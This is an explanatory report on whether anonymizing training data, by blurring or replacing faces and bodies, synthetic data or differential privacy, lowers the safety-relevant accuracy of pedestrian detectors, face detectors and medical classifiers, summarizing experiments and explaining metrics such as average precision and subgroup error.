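# Does anonymizing training data degrade safety-relevant model performance?

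## What is being protected, and how is a safety cost measured?

Anonymization changes data about people so that nobody can identify them. Companies and hospitals anonymize training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from, because street photographs show pedestrians' faces and clinical records contain patients' names. They also have a legal reason, since the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts the use of data about identifiable people but does not cover anonymous data. However, anonymization also changes what the model learns from. A pedestrian detector may be trained only on images with blurred faces, and a diagnostic classifier may be trained on records that contain noise or describe patients who do not exist. Some of these models help to steer cars or read X-rays, where a loss of accuracy can injure someone.

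### Four families of protection

The oldest family of anonymization methods alters the pixels of a photograph. Obfuscation hides a region, usually a face or a number plate. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tried two common forms on street scenes, either painting the region flat grey or applying a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. They also tried generative replacement, in which a neural network fills the region with an artificial face or body. Their network is not given the original pixels inside the region, so this protects identity about as well as the grey patch while leaving something that looks like a person. All three methods leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

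Masking and pseudonymization replace identifying details in text. If a clinical note begins "Mrs Alvarez came to St Mary's on 3 March", masking changes it to "[NAME] came to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE]". Pseudonymization either substitutes realistic details, as in "Mrs Pereira came to Northfield on 9 March", so that the text still reads like a clinical note, or replaces the name with a code.

Synthetic data replace the whole dataset. A developer builds a generator, such as a graphics simulator or a neural network trained on real records, and trains the final model on its output. No synthetic patient corresponds to a real one, but a privacy risk may remain. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that someone with the right additional information may still be able to draw conclusions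 about a particular person from synthetic data.

Differential privacy usually leaves the records as they are and limits the training process. Suppose a hospital could train a model with one patient's record and again without it. Training involves chance, so each procedure could produce many different models, some likelier than others. Differential privacy requires that no result become much likelier because the patient's record was there. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the condition as

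Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and O is any set of possible results. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, often about one divided by the number of records. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller means stronger. At ε = 1, a result that has a 1% chance without the patient can have at most about a 2.7% chance with the patient (plus δ). At ε = 8 the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the formula on its own promises very little. Developers can add the necessary noise to the input data or to the model's output, but for neural networks they commonly use DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise at every step.

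Under the GDPR, the results of these methods may be pseudonymous or anonymous. Pseudonymous data can be attributed to a person only with extra information, such as a key, which the holder must keep separately and secure. They are still personal data, so the regulation applies. Data are anonymous, and fall outside the regulation, only when the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice. According to the EDPB's draft, that likelihood need not be zero, and the same data can be personal for a hospital that holds the key but anonymous for a laboratory that has no realistic way of getting it.

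Engineers often use "anonymized" more loosely than the legal definition allows. Papers routinely describe datasets of blurred faces as anonymized, but *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) found that practical implementations of Gaussian blur are reversible enough to break privacy. Such a dataset may well not be anonymous in the legal sense.

### Errors that can injure someone

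Safety-relevant performance is how well a model avoids errors that can hurt people, such as a car's detector missing a pedestrian or a medical classifier missing a tumour. A model may also do well on ordinary cases but fail in fog or on images from an unfamiliar scanner, or work for most people but fail far more often for one group.

The most direct measure is the miss rate, the share of real objects or cases that a model fails to find. It ignores false alarms, so a detector could get its miss rate close to zero by drawing boxes everywhere. Researchers therefore usually report average precision (AP), which accounts for both misses and false alarms. The detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. To compute AP, researchers sort the boxes from most to least confident, then go down the list tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects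 found so far).

Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Each correct box raises recall by 25 percentage points, and precision at those three boxes is 100%, 100% and 75%. The formula in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds the results, so average precision (AP) is 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 75%, or about 69%. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, who therefore adds nothing to AP, and the miss rate is 25%.

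A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, while many benchmarks average AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. mAP is the mean AP over object classes, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

The common measure for diagnostic classifiers is AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if privacy protection lowered every patient's score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a clinic that kept its old cut-off would miss more patients with the disease.

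All of these numbers are averages over a test set, and an average can stay still while one group fares much worse. Subgroup error is the error rate within a single group. Imagine a test with 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200, or 2%, use wheelchairs:

| | Pedestrians | Missed after training on original data | Missed after training on protected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
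| Everyone else | 9,800 | 980 (10%) | 960 (9.8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

The miss rate for wheelchair users has doubled, but the overall miss rate has not changed. Even without the small improvement for everyone else, the overall rate would be 10.2%, a change that most readers would put down to chance. AUROC dilutes the damage just as much. If 2% of the patients with a disease belong to one group, and the chance that the model ranks one of them above a healthy patient falls from 90% to 80%, the overall AUROC drops from 90.0% to 89.8%. The only remedy is to report the group separately, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that most of the medical studies in their review did no subgroup analysis.

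Averages also give a harmless miss the same weight as a deadly one. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, whom the detector must find, with a vehicle 50 metres behind that is driving the other way. Its alternative score weights each missed object by how close a collision is and how badly it would hurt someone. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies a related idea to a recorded street scene with nine objects. The detector found five and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the four objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car could have hit at a speed likely to kill, and that miss alone reduced the safety score to zero. Hukkelås and Lindseth report AP, which does not distinguish harmless misses from deadly ones.

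### Testing on real people

To measure a safety cost, researchers train the same model once on original data and once on protected data, then compare the two versions' errors on the same test examples. The choice of test examples matters more than any other choice in the design.

For most safety uses, the test images should be originals, because a car's camera films real faces and a clinic examines real patients, whatever the developer did to the training set. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on anonymized street scenes and scored every model on the untouched validation images. *Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models* (2025) also tests on unaltered images, comparing two otherwise identical face detectors, one trained on real faces and one on faces that software had painted over.

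If the test images are anonymized as well, the test measures how well the model would perform in a world where everyone's face is blurred. This can overstate how well it would perform on the road. In one of their experiments, Hukkelås and Lindseth suspected that the detector had learned to associate blurring artifacts with human bodies. Such a detector would do well on blurred test images, but on the road it would be relying on a cue that real pedestrians lack.

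*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports how blurring faces affects classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, most of them objects and animals. In the main experiment, faces were blurred in both the training and the test images, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right category is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 0.4 percentage points on average. That figure applies to a classifier that will also be given images with blurred faces in use. The small loss is not surprising, since only 17% of the images contain a face. Whether the test images are blurred should matter more when the model's task is to detect people.

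A third design involves no retraining. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) took a trained model that locates joints and facial points, ran it on original driving footage, and treated its output as correct. They then ran it on protected versions of the same footage and scored the agreement. On their own recordings, the score was 54.1 with blurred heads and 79.6 with artificial ones. This score shows how much the protection changes an existing model's output, which is useful for someone who wants to label protected footage automatically. It does not show how a new model trained on that footage would perform on real pedestrians, and they state that it is not accuracy against human labels.

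A model should therefore be tested on the kind of data it will process in use, which is occasionally protected data. Chen and colleagues study a system that the state criminal police of Baden-Württemberg, in Germany, use to search closed cases for documents similar to a new one. The police must anonymize closed cases before storing them, so the system will search anonymized images and should be tested on them. Of the five studies they compare, three trained on anonymized images and tested on originals, one ran existing models on anonymized images, and their own trained and tested on anonymized images. Because these setups differ, the five studies' results should not be ranked together.

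The better design is not always possible. Public driving datasets such as nuScenes and A2D2 are released with faces or heads already blurred, so outside researchers have no originals from those recordings to test on.

### Telling a small loss from chance

Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because the network starts from random numbers and usually sees the examples in a random order. The final score therefore varies slightly, and a drop of a few tenths of a point between runs may have nothing to do with privacy.

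Hukkelås and Lindseth trained each model three times from different random starting points and reported the average score with its standard error, an estimate of how far that average may be from the average over unlimited runs. On Cityscapes, a German dataset of street scenes, a model that outlines road users scored 36.7 ± 0.1 AP after training on original images and 36.4 ± 0.2 after training on images with blurred faces. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, the scores were 20.2 ± 0.2 and 20.5 ± 0.1. With three runs per condition and this much variation, a difference would have to exceed roughly 0.6 points to be statistically significant. Neither the loss on Cityscapes nor the gain on BDD100K is that large, but a true loss of 0.3 points could easily go undetected.

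More runs make smaller losses detectable, and so does repeating the comparison on many models. The ImageNet researchers trained fifteen network designs three times each, and blurring lowered every design's average top-5 accuracy, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. If blurring made no difference and each design were equally likely to go up or down, all fifteen would fall about once in 33,000 tries. The designs share training and test images, so they are not fully independent, but the loss is almost certainly real, though tiny.

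Repeated training cannot make up for a shortage of test cases. In the wheelchair example, an increase from 20 misses to 40 among 200 wheelchair users is unlikely to be due to chance. If the test had only 1,000 pedestrians, it would include 20 wheelchair users, and the same doubling would be from two misses to four, which could easily be chance. A hundred more training runs would still be tested on those 20 people, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model fails wheelchair users has to film more of them.

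## When does hiding faces make an image model worse?

Hiding faces should matter little in ImageNet, because only three of its 1,000 categories are about people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Most of the faces belong to people who happen to be in a photo of something else, such as a husky or a beer bottle. To find the faces they would hide, Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, ran Amazon's commercial face detector over all 1,431,093 images and paid crowd workers to correct the boxes it drew. This gave them 562,626 faces in 243,198 images. Faces appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom images but only 0.1% of the images of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish.

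They then made two protected copies of the dataset. In one they blurred each face, fading the blur at the edges to avoid a hard border. In the other they covered each face with a flat grey patch. They trained networks on each version and tested each network on images treated the same way as its training set. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points with blur and 0.7 with the grey patch, which removes everything inside the box around the face, while blur leaves some detail.

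A few categories lost far more accuracy. Blurring faces lowered top-5 accuracy by 8.7 points for "mask", 8.9 for "harmonica" and 6.0 for "snorkel". People hold or wear all three against the face, and the boxes marking faces covered 25% to 31% of the boxes marking these objects. Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture a network relied on, and found that it used the mask or harmonica in the original photograph but the wrong region in the blurred one.

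Categories in which faces covered more of the object tended to lose more top-5 accuracy (the correlation across all 1,000 categories was 0.46). This overlap accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy loss between categories. For top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's single best guess, the correlation was 0.32.

Some of the remaining variation has nothing to do with faces. After blurring, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although most of those pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look nearly alike, and the networks trained on blurred images happened to predict "Siberian husky" more often. The loss for masks is more reliable because it appears in top-5 accuracy, which is little affected by confusion between lookalikes. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category, so 8.7 points is about four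 photographs.

The mask figure is also hard to apply because the test images were blurred. If blurring smeared the mask in a test photograph, the network may have failed because the mask was no longer visible, a problem that a camera in a hospital corridor would not have. Yang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, training on blurred images and testing on originals. Average top-5 accuracy was 0.67 points lower than after training on originals, and no network design lost much more than one point. They gave no breakdown by category for this test, so it is unclear how well a network trained only on blurred faces recognizes a mask in an unblurred image.

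Many developers use ImageNet only to pretrain a network, which they then adapt to a smaller dataset for the task they care about. Yang and colleagues tested this on four tasks, using unblurred images for the adaptation. After pretraining on original images, a mid-sized network called ResNet-34 reached 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and 57.8% on SUN, which has 397 kinds of scene. After pretraining on blurred images, it reached 97.0% and 57.9%. On PASCAL VOC, an object-detection benchmark, mean average precision was 79.4 with original images and 79.3 with blurred ones. Average precision for people did not fall (84.4 with original images and 84.8 with blurred ones).

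Their fourth task was to recognize facial attributes, such as a smile or eyeglasses, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Two of the eight network designs did worse after pretraining on blurred images: AlexNet fell from 55.5 to 50.7 mAP and ShuffleNet from 55.6 to 52.5. The other six did as well or better. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly teaches general features such as edges and textures, and that the network learns faces later, during adaptation. If so, a developer could pretrain on blurred images, then adapt the network on a small set of unblurred faces from people who have consented. Adaptation in this experiment used 5,000 portraits.

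### Models trained on captions

Image-text models learn from photographs paired with their captions, usually by the hundred million, and can then sort pictures into categories that nobody trained them on specifically. CLIP is the best-known design. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, built a public pool of 12.8 billion such pairs from the web, and their download software blurs faces by default. To check what this costs, they filtered a smaller pool of 128 million pairs in two different ways and trained CLIP models on each selection with and without the blur:

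| | ImageNet accuracy, faces visible | ImageNet accuracy, faces blurred | Average of 38 tasks, faces visible | Average of 38 tasks, faces blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, English captions only | 20.9 | 19.6 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| Best-matching 30% of pairs | 28.7 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Gadre and colleagues call the effect negligible. That seems fair for the averages, although a drop from 20.9 to 19.6 is a relative loss of about 6%, and they report no repeated runs that would show how much of it is chance. The blurred data also still contained a few unblurred faces because their face detector missed some. In a hand-checked sample, it caught every clearly visible face in about 91% of the images that had any.

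Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger model. They trained MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP, from scratch on 2.1 billion pairs and tested it on unaltered images. ImageNet accuracy was 64.8% when faces in the training data were visible and 64.4% when they were either blurred or covered with black boxes. On German traffic signs, blur raised accuracy by 3.5 points and black boxes lowered it by 2.6. Traffic signs do not have faces, so these changes probably reflect how much scores vary between training runs for unrelated reasons. The 0.4-point loss on ImageNet is therefore hard to distinguish from no loss.

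Models that generate images may be more sensitive to face blurring. Gadre and colleagues warn that a generator trained only on blurred faces has no good examples to imitate. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) provides some evidence for this. The experiment used OASIS, which generates a photograph from a map marking where each object should go, and measured how well a separate model could recognize those objects in the generated image. When OASIS was trained on blurred faces, this score was 5.0 points lower on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs, and 0.4 points lower on Cityscapes. The baseline was OASIS's published scores rather than a fresh run, so part of the gap may come from small differences in training.

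### A face detector that has never seen a face

In all these experiments the face was mostly a bystander. Klomp, van Rijn and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Fakes*, chose the opposite case and trained face detectors on hidden faces. They took WIDER FACE, a standard benchmark of photographs with a labelled box around each face, and anonymized the training faces in seven different ways. They trained a detector called DSFD on each version and tested it on original photographs. Three of the methods were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network paints faces while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the contest improves both. Averaged over easy, medium and hard test faces, the detector's mAP after increasing amounts of training was:

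| Training images | 7,500 steps | 15,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 87 | 91 |
| Faces blurred | 25 | 23 | 16 |
| Faces pixelated | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| Whole image blurred | 66 | 76 | 82 |
| Faces replaced by Sun2018 (GAN) | 53 | 51 | 44 |
| Faces replaced by CIAGAN (GAN) | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Faces replaced by DeepPrivacy (GAN) | 83 | 85 | 88 |

With a black box over each face, the seventh method, the score on medium faces was zero.

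The collapse follows from how a detector learns. During training it guesses where the faces are, compares its guesses with the labelled boxes, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure defines a face, so the detector learns whatever distinguishes the labelled boxes from the rest of the picture. In ordinary photographs, that means eyes, noses and the outline of a head. Blurring every face leaves a smooth patch with straight edges in each box. The patch is a nearly perfect clue because almost nothing else in the picture looks like it, and it is much simpler than a face, so the detector learns to find patches. Klomp and colleagues call the result a "blur-box" detector. Images from a real camera contain no such patches, which leaves the detector with very little it can use to find faces.

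A visible trace like this patch is called an anonymization artefact. In the table, more training improved the detector when it trained on original faces but made it worse when it trained on blurred ones, as it came to rely more on the patch. This is the clearest sign that the detector had learned the artefact. Training on faces from Sun2018, which had visible seams where the new face met the old picture, produced the same decline.

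DeepPrivacy avoided most of this. It blacks out the real face and generates a new one from the surroundings and seven keypoints, which mark the positions of features such as the eyes and shoulders. The new face has eyes, a nose and a mouth in plausible places and blends into the photograph. After full training, the detector scored 88.3 mAP, against 91.0 with original faces. Klomp and colleagues suspected that DeepPrivacy did better than the other two GANs because it had been trained on 1.47 million faces, while they had 40,000 and 16,000. When the researchers retrained it on 38,000 faces, the detector still reached about 84, well above its scores with the other two, so the amount of data was only part of the reason. The keypoints seem to matter too. CIAGAN uses 27 of the 68 facial landmarks that a separate tool finds. That tool usually fails on faces narrower than about 50 pixels, and Klomp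 and colleagues had to black out any face it failed on. DeepPrivacy's seven keypoints work on faces as narrow as 10 pixels.

The gap between original and DeepPrivacy faces grew as the detector improved, from 1.6 points after 7,500 steps to 2.7 points. Klomp and colleagues think the generated faces are less varied than real ones, which leaves the detector weak on unusual cases. The faces it missed tended to be tiny, heavily covered or in an odd pose. The researchers expect the gap to widen as detectors get better, unless the generators improve as well.

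Their results also explain why running an existing face detector on anonymized images doesn't reliably predict the effect of training on them. *DisguisOR* (2023) tested the DSFD detector this way on video from operating rooms. The detector lost only 2% of its AP on the easier images when artificial faces replaced the real ones, and far more when the faces were blurred, pixelated or blacked out. But a detector trained on real faces can overlook a small flaw in an artificial one, while a detector trained on faces that all have that flaw will learn it.

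### Telling lost detail from a learned artefact

Hiding a face can make a model worse by removing detail that the task needs, as when a blur covers a harmonica, or by adding an artefact that the model learns instead of the real thing. A subtler edit can fix an artefact but cannot restore lost detail.

Blurring the whole image removes detail from faces without hinting at where they are, so the whole-image result in Klomp and colleagues' table separates these two effects fairly well. The detector for those images reached 82 and kept improving with training. Losing detail therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, while blurring only the faces lowered it by 75. The comparison is inexact because they blurred the whole image somewhat less strongly than the individual faces, but a modest difference in strength is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

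In the ImageNet study, the mismatch between training and use explains less of the loss. Networks trained on blurred images lost 0.4 points on blurred test images, where any artefact they had learned could still help them. They lost 0.67 on original test images, so the mismatch added only about a quarter of a point. This makes sense because blur appears on bystanders in hundreds of categories, so it is a poor clue to whether a picture shows a husky or a beer bottle. Yang and colleagues also softened the edges of their blur, which may have made it a weaker clue.

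Detecting people falls between these cases, because the face is a small part of the target but a reliable sign of it. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained a network to find people and their joints in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, after hiding only the faces, and tested it on the originals. Two scores matter here. Box AP measures how well the network finds each person, and keypoint AP how accurately it places the joints and facial points:

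| Faces in the training images | Box AP | Keypoint AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| Blurred | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Painted flat grey | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Replaced by DeepPrivacy2 | 54.3 | 60.6 |

Some loss in keypoint AP was inevitable, since a few of the keypoints are the eyes, ears and nose. The drop in box AP is more informative, because the network became worse at finding people even though their torsos and legs were fully visible. This led Hukkelås and Lindseth to suspect that the network had linked blurred or grey patches with human bodies. They did not test this directly, but it fits the fact that they hid the faces of about 64% of the people in the training set, which made the patches a common and easy clue. On street scenes, where most faces are tiny or turned away, the same treatment made no significant difference.

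Generated faces recovered most of the loss in box AP but left keypoint AP 4.6 points down. One likely reason is that the face generator did not receive the positions of the eyes and nose, so the ones it generated did not match the labeled positions. This third kind of damage, a mismatch between image and label, is easy to overlook because the images look fine.

Mahloujifar and colleagues report much smaller losses on the same collection. Training on blurred faces lowered box AP by 0.9 to 1.1 points, and training on faces covered by black boxes lowered it by 0.9 to 1.2. Body-pose scores fell by about 2 points. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not state whether they also hid the faces in the COCO test images. If they did, a network that had learned to look for black boxes would have found them in the test, and the scores would not have shown the damage. The studies also differ in their tasks and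 in the software that located the faces, so the test images may not be the whole explanation. For a detector that will run on footage of real people, Hukkelås and Lindseth's larger figures are safer to rely on because they come from original test images.

### Newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Many recent models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and compare every tile with every other. Lee and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Chen and colleagues, trained both kinds on COCO images with people and vehicles blurred, pixelated, distorted or masked out, then tested them on unaltered images. The convolutional networks lost less accuracy than transformers of similar size. Hiding people also reduced accuracy on objects that often appear next to them.

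It is less clear whether a bigger model helps. Lee and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance, but when Hukkelås and Lindseth compared three sizes of network on COCO with artificial faces, the larger ones lost more. Klomp and colleagues' widening gap is consistent with the second result if stronger detectors are better at learning the slight flaws in artificial faces. The evidence is too mixed for a developer to assume that a larger model will eliminate the performance loss from anonymization.

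### Masks, goggles and tired drivers

Some safety systems depend on seeing the face, such as software that checks for goggles on a building site, masks in a hospital, or signs of sleep in a lorry driver. No published study appears to have trained one of these systems on anonymized faces and tested it on real ones, so what follows is a prediction based on the experiments above.

Blurring faces is likely to ruin a model that has to detect masks or goggles. Suppose a developer blurs every face in 10,000 photographs of workers, half of them wearing goggles. The goggles sit inside the face box, so the blur removes most of the difference between the two groups. The network has to learn from whatever is left, such as a dark tint across the eyes or the strap behind the ear. It may also learn an accidental clue, such as the workshop where most of the goggled workers stood. Testing might not reveal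 this if the test photographs came from the same workshops. ImageNet's "mask" category lost 8.7 points, which probably understates the danger because the network only had to include "mask" among five guesses out of 1,000 categories and could use the rest of the picture. A goggles detector has to tell apart two workers who may differ only in the blurred region.

Generative replacement would remove the blur patch but could make the labels wrong. A generator that has never seen the original face cannot determine whether the worker wore goggles. If it puts a bare face on a worker labelled "goggles", the network learns from a wrong example. *DisguisOR* shows how easily this could happen. It can give the people in its operating-room video artificial faces without masks, which improved the results because face detectors could then use the nose and mouth. But a hospital that used the same video to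 train a mask detector would be training it on masked staff shown with bare faces.

Drowsiness is harder still, because the signal is in small movements. *In-the-wild Drowsiness Detection from Facial Expressions* (2020) describes the driver's face as arguably the richest source of evidence, and its system judges ten seconds of video at a time. Blurring hides the eyelids, and an artificial face's eyelids may not move as the driver's did. According to *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026), GANs that work from facial landmarks often fail to preserve pose and gaze. If the generator also creates each frame separately, the eyes could open and close at random, and the training data would lose a sleepy driver's slow blinks. Hiding faces may also make larger movements harder to recognize. *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection*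 (2018) found that blurring, masking or adding noise to faces made a model less accurate at recognizing people's actions on both datasets tested.

Developers can hide less of each face. *NullFace* (2025) presents a generator that lets the user choose which facial features stay visible, so a developer could keep the eyes or the goggles and replace the rest, though it produces each image more slowly than GANs do. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, suggests keeping only the segments that show the eyes and mouth. Both options would preserve the signal but leave part of a real face in the dataset, and eyes can help identify someone.

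In the drowsiness system from 2020, software turns each ten-second clip into a grid of 18 by 100 numbers describing the driver's head pose, expressions and apparent emotions, and the classifier learns from the grid rather than the video. Instead of hiding faces, a company could compute those numbers from the original video inside the vehicle, store them with the labels and delete the footage. The measurements would come from the driver's real eyelids, so the classifier would not learn from blurred or painted eyes. However, nobody could go back later and extract a measurement that the first version had left out.

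## Do driving datasets with hidden faces or bodies produce worse pedestrian detectors?

Hiding faces should degrade pedestrian detectors less than face detectors, because pedestrian detectors can also learn from a person's legs, clothing and outline. But acquaintances and software can still recognize someone with a hidden face by clothing, build or walk, so some developers hide the whole body, which leaves a detector almost no real pedestrian features to learn from. Hukkelås and Lindseth tested both approaches on street scenes.

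The researchers used 2,975 training images from Cityscapes, which show 17,919 people, and about 7,000 from BDD100K, which show 9,954. They made six anonymized copies of each dataset by blurring, painting grey or replacing either the faces or the whole bodies. They trained Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object and names its class, three times on each copy and three times on each original dataset. They then tested the networks on original images, 500 from Cityscapes and 1,000 from BDD100K.

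To hide bodies, they used the outlines that human labellers had already drawn. This way no pedestrian stayed visible just because a detection tool had overlooked them. They did leave out crowds, which have no separate outline for each person, and people on bicycles and motorcycles. To hide faces, they ran a face detector and kept only the faces that overlapped an outlined person. AP for the person class came out as follows:

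| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces painted grey | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Faces replaced | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Bodies painted grey | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Bodies replaced | 20.3 | 12.8 |

### Hidden faces

Hukkelås and Lindseth report no significant loss from hiding faces in either dataset. Grey patches on BDD100K may be an exception, as person AP fell by 0.6 points. The two averages have standard errors of 0.1 or less, so this small loss is probably real.

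The face detector found a face on only 687 of the 9,954 people in BDD100K, or 7%. The others were mostly too far away, turned away or too blurry. The network therefore trained on more than 9,000 people whom anonymization had not altered, which partly explains the finding of no effect. In Cityscapes, the detector found faces on 25% of the people. In COCO, where blurring faces made a network much worse at locating joints, it found them on 64%.

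The difference seems to come from the images rather than the task. Hukkelås and Lindseth also trained Mask R-CNN, the same kind of network they had used for the street scenes, on COCO. They report in their appendix that blurring faces lowered AP for people from 55.3 to 51.9. The average over all object classes fell only from 40.9 to 40.7, so the loss for people is easy to miss in that average.

The small change is the right test for a developer who plans to blur faces in ordinary street footage, because the developer would be making the same change. But the result does not show that pedestrian detectors can do without faces. Results could be closer to those for COCO on a dataset filmed at crossings or in a car park, where more people face the camera at close range.

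A larger test came from Zenseact, a company that develops self-driving software. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes 100,000 street images from 14 European countries. A commercial service made two anonymized versions of each image, one with faces and number plates blurred and one with them replaced by artificial ones. The researchers trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv7, three times each on the originals and on each anonymized version, then tested them on originals. For Faster R-CNN, average precision across vehicles, pedestrians, and cyclists and similar road users was 30.2 after training on originals, 30.2 with blurring and 30.3 with replacement. The YOLOv7 figures were 33.6, 33.7 and 33.7. The researchers found no statistically significant loss.

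In their supplement, Faster R-CNN's pedestrian AP was 22.4 after training on original images, 22.2 with blur and 22.4 with replacement. The detector trained on originals scored 22.4 on original test images and 22.3 on blurred ones, so it hardly used faces. AP for the class that includes bicycles, motorcycles and wheelchairs fell slightly more with blur, from 26.2 to 25.7.

The Zenseact result is stronger than the BDD100K one because it covers many more images, two quite different detectors and a wide range of weather and light. But it is harder to check, because Zenseact released only the anonymized images, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with the originals.

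### How a generator paints a new pedestrian

Blurring and grey paint need only a few lines of code. Generative replacement needs a trained network, and Hukkelås and Lindseth used one of their own, DeepPrivacy2. It works on one person at a time:

1. The software cuts out a rectangle around the person and erases everything inside the person's outline. It widens the outline slightly so that no strip of the original coat or hair survives at the edge.
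2. A separate pose network, ViTPose, looks at the original picture and estimates where the shoulders, elbows, knees and other joints are. The software keeps each joint that ViTPose is at least 30% sure of.
3. The generator receives the rectangle with the hole in it, the joint positions and a list of random numbers. It fills the hole with a person in that pose, and the random numbers determine what the person looks like.
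4. The software pastes the result back into the street scene and moves on to the next person.

The generator, a GAN, receives the original pose but not the erased pixels. Posture therefore carries over into the new picture, and Hukkelås and Lindseth warn that someone might still recognize a person by their walk.

The face version is simpler. It generates a 128 by 128 pixel face from the surrounding image alone, without joint positions, so it can work on every face the detector finds.

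### Hidden bodies

Pedestrian detectors trained on images with blurred bodies failed almost completely, with one score falling from 35.0 to 2.1. Lost detail cannot explain the drop, because a person 400 pixels tall is still recognizable after the blur that Hukkelås and Lindseth used. More likely, the network learned to look for smooth patches, which real streets do not contain. The face detectors trained on blurred faces failed for the same reason. When grey silhouettes replaced the bodies, the detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.0.

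The overall score did not fully reflect this. On Cityscapes, mean AP over all eight classes fell only from 36.7 to 31.2 with grey bodies, because the networks could still find cars, buses and trucks. A buyer comparing two detectors by that number would think one was 15% worse, when it found almost no pedestrians.

Replacing the bodies recovered much of the lost score, but person AP still fell by 14.7 points on Cityscapes and 19.2 on BDD100K. On COCO, box AP for people fell from 55.7 to 24.0. Even when the researchers accepted any box that overlapped the true one by at least half, the score fell from 83.3 to 46.1, so the network was missing people, not just drawing loose boxes around them.

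On COCO, training on replaced bodies cut AP for people who fill a large part of the picture from 73.0 to 8.2, but AP for the smallest people fell only from 37.8 to 34.1. With grey bodies, AP for the smallest people was still 32.5, which would be almost impossible if every small person in the training set had been a grey shape. Many small people were probably left unaltered, and the detector learned to find people from them.

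### Why replaced bodies fall short

Hukkelås and Lindseth suspected three causes: errors in the estimated pose, bodies that look unnatural, and bodies that do not match the rest of the scene. They tested parts of this explanation.

The mismatch arises because the generator works on a cut-out rectangle. It may paint a brightly lit person who suits that rectangle but stands out in a street at dusk. Shifting the new person's colours to match the spread of colours in the original rectangle raised person AP on Cityscapes from 20.3 to 21.3. Adjusting the generator's random numbers step by step until the colours matched raised it to 21.5. That is still far below 35.0, so mismatched colours account for only about a point of the loss.

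A person's size in the image matters more. The generator always paints at 288 by 160 pixels, and people much smaller than that have visible flaws after rescaling. In BDD100K, 36% of the people occupied an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 24% in Cityscapes. Leaving those small people unchanged raised person AP from 12.8 to 19.9 on BDD100K and from 20.3 to 23.4 on Cityscapes.

However, this test does not prove that flawed small bodies were the problem. Leaving small people unchanged also put about 3,600 real people back into the BDD100K training set, and a detector would improve from those examples even if the artificial small bodies had been perfect. A cleaner test would have removed small people from training altogether. Leaving them unchanged also reduces privacy, since more than a third of the people are not anonymized, although people who appear that small are hard to recognize.

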